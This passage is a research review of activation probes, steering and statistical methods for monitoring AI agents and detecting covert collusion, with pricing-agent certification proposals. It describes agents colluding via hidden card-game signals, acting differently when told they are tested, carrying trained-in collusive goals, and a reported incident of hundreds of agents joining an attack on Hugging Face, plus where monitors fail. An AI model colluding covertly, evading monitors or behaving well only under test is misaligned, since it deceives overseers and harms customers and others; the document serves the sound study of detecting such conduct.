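**Behavioural testing takes less work than probing and needs no access to activations, so it will be the better choice for many purposes.** A probe reading could help when different preferences produce the same behaviour. For example, players who put weights of 0 and 0.45 on each other player's payoff both contribute nothing to a four-player public good with a return of 0.4, but only the second contributes when the return is 0.6. A reading that distinguished them in the first game would predict the difference in the second.

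The probabilities of the possible answers might distinguish them equally well, so the probe reading also has to do better than those probabilities. In a similar comparison, Sadeghi and Becker found that their probe was better than the uncertainty in the model's first word at detecting whether a correct answer was within reach, at least in two of three models when they considered only wrong answers. It was no better at distinguishing inconsistent errors from consistent ones.

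**There may be no stable preference to predict.** If wording and answer order change a model's choices, a forecast of any single choice will often be wrong. Researchers can instead predict the average and spread of its choices over many wordings. They can also test how well the model's choices under half the wordings predict its choices under the other half. If those predictions are also poor, the probe's poor forecasts may reflect an unstable model rather than a bad probe.

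**A trait may not lie along a single direction.** Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that time horizons from seconds to centuries lay along a curve in Qwen's activations, and Braun attributes unreliable steering partly to the assumption of a straight line. The forecasting test doesn't require a straight line, so it could compare a more flexible probe with a linear one. Testing on the unseen model families would show whether the flexible probe had learned something general or memorised the training examples.

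**Readings from different models aren't comparable.** Putting the same reference texts through every model and scaling the two means to 1 and −1 gives the readings common units, but it doesn't remove deeper differences between the models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes that read the last token separated tests from real use best in the middle to late layers of five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they were near chance in all but the first few layers. An overseer who probed the sixth model at the layer that worked for the others might wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell tests from real use.

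Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to learn a linear map between two models' activations, then used the map to transfer directions from one model to the other. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases, though most pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria. Forecasts for successive checkpoints of one model would avoid some of these difficulties and could still be useful to its developer.

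### From 8B models to the frontier

Most of the models in these experiments have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. Probes may work somewhat better in larger models. Bajwa and Poesio cite an earlier study in which the same type of probe for high-stakes situations scored 0.887 in an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.913 at 27 billion and 0.916 at 70 billion. Their own deception probe scored 0.706 on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.964 for an earlier probe in Llama-3.3-70B. This larger gap is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the two probes used different training setups.

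Larger models also make more coherent choices in some tasks. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave their deadline problem to 29 other models, and only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, avoided the impossible option at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models appeared to use a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines. If a model follows the payoffs closely, changing its welfare weight should have more predictable effects across games. Steering might also influence such a model less, just as it had less influence on factual answers that models gave consistently.

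Large models are still affected by irrelevant details. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o almost always favoured one label when the two investments were identical. All the models they tested are older than today's frontier models, and each had to answer with a single token. A model that reasons before answering might detect that the options are the same.

Readings are also harder to interpret when a model reasons before it chooses. In an 8B model that must answer immediately, the last token of the prompt comes right before the choice. A frontier model may first write thousands of words, considering several offers and revising its choice. A reading at the end of the prompt could then be a poor predictor of the final choice, while steering at every token could affect each step of the reasoning. Experimenters would have to take readings throughout the reasoning and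 test which ones still predict the choice.

Outside researchers can't read or change the activations of closed models, so only their developers can run these tests, as Anthropic did when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors. Failures in small-model experiments are a good guide to what developers should check, but developers still have to measure the best layer, the safe range of coefficients and the size of any effect again in each model. Running the forecasting test on models of several sizes from one open family would show whether readings become more useful as models grow.

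## Using activation readings to oversee groups of agents

The forecasting test takes readings from one model at a time, but an overseer of several agents also wants to know whether some of them are secretly working together, even though each agent's own behaviour may look ordinary. Suppose four agents advise an investment committee, and two have privately agreed to promote the same stock. One praises the company, and the other points out real risks in its competitors. Either report could pass as honest analysis, but the two together mislead the committee.

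Checking agents one by one produces more false alarms as a group grows. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest agents and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one agent in about 4% of honest groups of four and 63% of honest groups of 100.

### Combining scores when the colluders are unknown

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) treats detecting collusion as a statistical testing problem. Its framework, HELIOS, starts with a probe that gives each agent a score. The overseer then has to combine the scores without knowing which agents collude. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and ten can form 1,013.

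For each possible group, the overseer can calculate how many times more likely the scores are if that group is colluding than if nobody is, and keep the largest ratio. Under simplifying assumptions, such as independent, normally distributed scores, this gives simple rules. If collusion raises the score of one unknown agent, the overseer uses the highest score. If it raises the scores of exactly two agents out of four, the overseer subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

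Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, use a rule that works for any number of colluders. For a possible group C, it computes

S(C) = (mean score inside C − mean score outside C) / √(1/number inside + 1/number outside),

and the overseer keeps the largest value. For any given size, the best candidates are always the highest scorers, so there is only one group of each size to check. The scores below are invented.

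| Scores of the four agents | Highest score | Top two minus the rest | Largest S(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Two agents stand out in the top row, but ranking groups by their highest score puts that group last. The other two rules put it first. They are unaffected by anything that raises all four scores equally, such as a discussion about fraud, but for the same reason they would miss a group in which every agent colludes.

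Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best in every case. Taking the highest score works well when one colluder gives a strong signal, while averaging works better when several give weak ones. They also tested three rules with less theoretical support. One of these, activation alignment, measures how similar the agents' whole activations are to each other, without using the probe.

### Results on NARCBench

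To compare the rules, Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench. In its Core tasks, a committee of four agents chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. Each of the 50 scenarios runs once with honest agents and once with two colluders, who have a private channel and a secret instruction to push for the weaker option. Rose and colleagues trained their probes on the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders coordinated and voted as instructed.

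They then applied the probes, without retraining, to two new sets of tasks. The Transfer tasks include code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. In the Stego tasks, four agents play blackjack, and one of them uses ordinary-sounding table talk to covertly tell a partner how favourable the remaining cards are. The table shows the AUROC of the worst and best of the five rules.

| Model | Transfer | Stego |
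|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (three of the six Transfer tasks) | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best rule scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the card game in every model, but the best rule varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, activation alignment scored 0.99, while the rule that compares the top two agents with the rest scored 0.40. On the Transfer tasks in Qwen3-32B, activation alignment was the worst rule. An overseer has to choose a rule before knowing who colluded, so the best score in each row overstates how well an overseer can expect to do.

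With the false-alarm rate set to 1%, the best rule for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of collusion runs on the Transfer tasks. That figure is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of nearly 3%.

Reading the table talk was a weak alternative to activation readings until the reader had seen relevant examples. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of the 20 collusive card games after seeing examples from the committee tasks, and all 20 after seeing examples of covert card counting, with no false alarms in either case. The transcripts therefore contained evidence of the collusion.

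### Collusion that nobody instructed

Detection was much weaker when the agents had no instruction to collude. In one test, two agents repeatedly reviewed each other's work, but a bug cut their messages short, so neither could review it properly. They sometimes approved it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Their best rule scored 0.73, activation alignment scored 0.64, and the other three were at chance. Claude Sonnet 5 found stated reasoning about collusion in only two of the 229 rounds.

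It isn't clear that these agents were colluding, because an agent that approves work it can't check may just have poor judgement. The researchers say they still need to find out which was the case. They also tried a task with a shared message board, but only four agents showed the behaviour they wanted to detect, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

Mohsin and Rahman applied their own probe to published episodes from the earlier study that inspired the reviewing test. The probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly. An overseer who had replaced text monitoring with this probe would have done worse.

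### Instructions and decisions

In NARCBench, every colluder has read a secret instruction to collude and no honest agent has. A probe could therefore get a perfect score just by detecting the instruction. Rose and colleagues checked that a probe couldn't separate two random halves of the honest agents, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because neither half had the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman tested it directly by adding refusers, agents that receive the same instruction as the colluders plus a sentence saying they have decided not to go along. The refusers decline in the private channel. The main experiment used Qwen3-14B, with 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 episodes without collusion.

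The researchers compared three probes. The first followed the NARCBench recipe, which contrasts colluders with honest agents. The second also included refusers among its negative examples. For the third, the researchers instructed agents to collude but told them they could decide whether to go along. Of these, 1,802 colluded and 560 refused, and the researchers trained the probe on the clearest colluders and the refusers. Since both groups had the same prompt, this probe couldn't succeed by detecting the instruction.

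They then tested how well each probe separated colluders from refusers. For the last column, they reran the public messages through the model without the instruction or the private conversation.

| Training examples | AUROC with the instruction | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | 0.46 | not reported |
| Colluders and non-colluders, including refusers | 1.00 | 0.61 |
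| Agents that chose freely | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The NARCBench recipe couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers. Training the probe with refusers seemed to solve the problem, but most of the improvement disappeared when the instruction to collude was removed. The probe may have learned to detect prompts that had this instruction but lacked the sentence about refusing. It also flagged 59% of the episodes in which the colluders had the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for their target.

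The fall from 1.00 to 0.61 may overstate the problem, because messages without their original context are unlike anything in the probe's training data. Performance also fell less in other settings, to 0.75 on code review, 0.77 in Qwen3-32B and 0.80 in Mistral-Small-24B. The probe trained on free choices kept more of its performance under the same change, which is evidence that activations also contain some information about the decision.

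The secret instruction also complicates comparisons between probes and text monitors. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A classifier given the option each agent had supported in each round caught 5% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the probe trained with refusers caught 86%. Much of the probe's advantage comes from the secret instruction, which was in the context that produced the activations but not in the public text.

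The timing of the readings can also inflate results. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. They say NARCBench's Core tasks have this flaw. Rose and colleagues place the Core readings in the discussion rounds in one passage and at the final vote in another.

### A goal trained into the weights

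A model can also acquire a goal in training, in which case the goal won't appear in its prompt. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed, and another on the replies of agents that coordinated honestly. They gave every agent the same honest prompt. The copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time in a pilot, and the honest copy never did.

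The probe trained with refusers separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe trained on free choices scored 0.93. Both probes were trained only on agents with instructions. On public messages written before any colluder had argued for the target, they still scored 0.99 and 0.89. A probe that responds to instructions can therefore also respond to a goal the agent was not instructed to pursue.

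The alarm thresholds transferred poorly, though. The probe trained with refusers flagged every group that had the collusive goal, but also 21% of groups with the honest copy. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive groups. The experiment covered ten scenarios, and fine-tuning on colluders' replies may have left traces of their style that a probe could detect instead of the goal.

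### Comparing agents without labels

All these probes need examples of collusion, and overseers won't always have examples of the kind they face. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 that nobody had anticipated. About 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unmonitored message board, and around 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

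Their method, J-PACT, looks for pairs of agents that have more in common with each other than with the rest of the group. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a weighted list of words that the model is disposed to say. If zᵢ is the share of agent i's total weight that falls on a given word, two agents share that word to the degree

gᵢⱼ = √(zᵢ × zⱼ).

J-PACT then subtracts the average degree to which either agent shares the word with agents outside the pair, and counts negative results as zero. Suppose the word "mislead" has a share of 9% for agent A, 4% for B, 1% for C and 0% for D. A and B share it to degree 0.06. Their average with C and D is 0.0125, so the result is 0.0475. A word with the same share for all four agents, perhaps because it names the topic, gives a result of zero.

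The method averages these differences over words, layers and rounds, and the highest-scoring pair determines the group's score. The table gives the mean AUROC over four open models, with NARCBench's probes for comparison.

| Tasks | J-PACT | Probes trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Stego | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Transfer | 0.519 | 0.729 |

J-PACT did no better than chance on the Transfer tasks, where agents have different jobs. Two honest programmers may share ideas that a reviewer doesn't, and the method can't distinguish this from collusion. It also had only one reading per agent in those tasks. On the Core tasks, its score rose from 0.78 with one round of readings to 0.92 with three. J-PACT compares the agents' activations directly, so they must all run on the same model.

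With four agents, J-PACT can find how the group divides into pairs but not which pair is colluding. In 99% of the Core runs it flagged, the highest-scoring pair was either the colluders or the two honest agents.

Even without labels, a method can detect the secret instruction rather than the decision to collude. The colluding pair had read similar secret instructions and talked in private, so they would share concepts even if both had refused. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, words about misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in the readouts of 86 out of 100 colluders before they replied, and in 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. The two conditions differ in both the instruction and the decision. Testing J-PACT on pairs that received the secret instructions but refused to collude would help separate their effects.

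### How many alarms would be true

The best version of the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose an overseer uses it on 100,000 groups of agents, of which one in 1,000 is colluding. It would catch 45 of the 100 colluding groups and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 4% of its 1,044 alarms would be correct.

In general, if recall r is the share of colluding groups that the monitor catches, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of groups that collude, the share of alarms that are true is

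rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alarms true but misses more collusion. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the same probe caught 24% of attempts. The overseer would then get 24 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 19% of alarms would be true, but it would miss 76 colluding groups.

A second check can also help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another monitor with the original error rates would confirm about 20 of the 45 true alarms and 10 of the 999 false ones, so two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be true. Two probes on the same activations probably wouldn't do this well. Honest agents that coordinated in private caused this probe's worst false alarms, and they could easily mislead another probe too. Prices, votes or records of what the agents did would make a better second check.

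### Auditing before release

Auditors can reduce the base-rate problem by creating the cases they want to study. If a tenth of the groups in a test collude, 83% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. Auditors also have time to examine each alarm and repeat the run.

Auditors could use activation readings to look for goals that training has left in a model. The results for fine-tuned copies are encouraging, but auditors would have to reset the threshold using versions of the model that they have good reason to consider honest. Mohsin and Rahman also found that a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on one task produced more false alarms on another. The rate rose to 2.5% when they moved the probe and threshold from committee votes to code review, and to 4% in the other direction.

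Auditors should also include refusers and agents that coordinate honestly in their tests, take readings before the outcome, and measure how well a trivial method performs. A classifier that used only message length, number of messages, speaking position and group size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.54.

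Agents may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. When Rose and colleagues told Qwen3-32B agents that they were under evaluation, the average AUROC of the top-two rule on new tasks fell from 0.89 to 0.82. The agents still colluded, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if a model behaves well only during the audit.

### Live alarms

A live monitor takes readings while the agents work. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee task, an alarm based on the probe trained with refusers caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. It usually went off in the same round the instruction arrived.

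An operator who writes all the prompts doesn't need a probe to find such an instruction. The alarm would be more useful if the instruction came from outside, for example in a document an agent reads while working. The researchers suggest this use but haven't tested it.

Checking a group every round gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. To limit this risk, Rose and colleagues describe a method in which the monitor keeps a running product W. It starts at 1 and is multiplied each round by a number e, which is large when the scores look suspicious and averages no more than 1 for honest groups. If the alarm goes off when W reaches 1/α, the chance that an honest group ever triggers it is at most α, however many rounds the group plays. With α = 1%, W has to reach 100, so three rounds with e = 5 are enough to raise the alarm, since 5³ = 125.

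They haven't yet tested this method on agents. Its guarantee also depends on knowing how honest groups score, which can change with the prompt's wording. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, honest agents with an extra instruction scored higher than expected on wordings the probe hadn't seen. Setting the threshold on a separate wording brought the false-alarm rate back to the intended 1%.

When collusion is rare, most alarms will be false even if the detector is well calibrated. An alarm could justify delaying a payment or asking a person to review a decision, but it is weak grounds for penalising the agents' owner.

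### Steering as a correction

An overseer who can read activations can often change them too. In the pricing experiment, steering two sellers away from collusion brought their profits close to the competitive level. Mohsin and Rahman tried a similar correction by removing the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the colluders wrote. This lowered the share of collusion attempts that succeeded from 41% to 26%. When they removed a random direction instead, the share was 43%, so the drop was specific to the probe's direction.

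This is some evidence that the model normally uses the direction when it colludes, which is one of the five claims in the previous section. But most of the successful collusion remained. Adding the direction to agents that refused to collude didn't make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text, so the direction doesn't by itself control whether an agent colludes.

A correction could also suppress useful cooperation, because honest coordinators have high readings on some of these probes. The experiment reports only how often collusion succeeded. Before using one, an operator should check whether honest agents still share information and complete their tasks with the correction in place.

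The probe still flagged all the corrected episodes, so a high reading after steering is not a sign that the correction has failed. The operator has to judge the correction by what the agents do.

### Certifying market agents

Regulators could require behavioural tests before allowing an agent to set prices. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues argue that such tests are needed because the law mostly relies on evidence of an agreement or an intention to collude. Tacit collusion is largely legal in the major economies, partly because people find it hard to sustain without communicating. If AI agents can sustain it without leaving such evidence, firms should have to show in advance that their agents compete.

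They propose several principles for a certificate:

- The tests stay off the public internet and change often.
- Examiners measure prices and profits, and disregard the agent's stated intentions.
- The agent faces copies of itself as well as opponents known to collude or compete.
- The certificate covers a fixed prompt, and fine-tuning, steering or additional instructions void it.

One objection is that a simulated market with two sellers is too artificial to predict behaviour in a real one. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets have features that make collusion easier, such as stable competitors and predictable demand. But real markets can also have more sellers, and adding a third seller lowered prices in the pricing experiments described earlier. Certification should therefore include tests in markets with different numbers of sellers.

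Another objection is that the law would hold machines to a stricter standard than people, who may legally follow a competitor's price. The reply is that the law tolerates this only because tacit collusion between people is unstable and hard to prove. Profits varied widely between models in the simulated market, which shows that how far AI agents differ from people in this respect depends on the model. This variation supports testing each agent but counts against a general presumption that reasoning agents collude.

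Some critics think courts can adapt existing law by looking at market outcomes, and that new requirements would be premature while models are changing so fast. Riemer and colleagues answer that high prices can have innocent causes, and that regulators can't calculate the competitive price in a real market because they don't know the true demand. But the same difficulty would also stop regulators from confirming that a certified agent still competes after release.

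In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose a broader scheme in which an accredited evaluator would run an agent through many economic games, estimate its preferences, and check whether those preferences predict its behaviour in new settings. Each certificate would cover a particular model version, prompt, set of tools and area of use, and a change to any of these would require another test. Developers whose agents passed could receive some legal protection if the agents later caused harm, or insurers could require certification before covering high-risk systems.

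Their own pricing result shows why the tests must include the intended market. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to ask what would happen if everyone acted as it did. When the prompt encouraged it to explore, this version moved towards competitive prices. But if "everyone" means only the two sellers, that reasoning favours the monopoly price, the best price for a seller if its rival charges the same. The formula behind the training would therefore have been a poor guide to the agent's pricing.

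An agent could also recognise a test and compete only while being tested, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during official tests. Chen and colleagues propose varying the payoffs and descriptions so widely that a firm couldn't prepare for them all. Riemer and colleagues suggest using probes to check whether the model represents its situation as a test. The earlier results on test awareness showed that such a probe can fail in a new model if examiners choose the wrong layer, so a low reading wouldn't prove that the agent was unaware of the test.

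### Who can read the activations

A company that runs its own agents on open-weight models can read every activation, while one that rents a closed model would need the provider to run probes on its behalf. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer, which may grant them access for testing before release. The certification scheme from Chen and colleagues avoids this problem because evaluators only need to query the model.

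Access is harder to arrange when the agents belong to competitors. If two sellers rent the same model, its provider could compare their agents, but it would handle confidential information from both firms while earning money from both. If they use different models, J-PACT can't compare the agents, and their probe scores have no common scale. Each provider could instead report how an agent's score ranks against honest traffic on its own model, for example whether it falls in the top 1%. None of the studies above tests this.

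### Which level of altruism is right

Even with full access, an overseer wouldn't know what reading to aim for. In the earlier pricing example, altruism between two sellers raised prices and harmed buyers. GPT-4o may show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues put its guilt parameter, which measures dislike of being ahead, at 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. In their market simulation, GPT-4o's prices drifted to the monopoly level or above when the prompt warned against undermining profits. An overseer who certified agents based only on generosity in simple games could approve one that overcharges customers.

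Choosing the labels for a collusion probe involves a similar decision. In HELIOS, an outside party such as the operator decides which actions count as harmful. This works when a company wants its own code reviewed honestly. But a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to label them as harmful, so its monitor could be accurate by the seller's labels and still never protect customers.

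Chen and colleagues suggest that regulators set up a safety board to choose standards for each area, with public debate about them. The board might compare the prices set by pricing agents with competitive prices, and test whether agents that manage other people's money return what they owe. Different standards make sense because agents have different duties. An agent that negotiates for a buyer should normally put the buyer's interests ahead of the seller's, so a regulator has little reason to make it generous to the seller.

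Standards for outcomes would be easier to defend than a required level of altruism. A board could limit how far prices may rise above the competitive level in test markets, and let developers meet the limit through prompts, training or steering. Activation readings could then help developers find out why an agent failed. Each test would also have to include effects on people who aren't players in the game, so a pricing test would measure buyers' gains or losses as well as sellers' profits.
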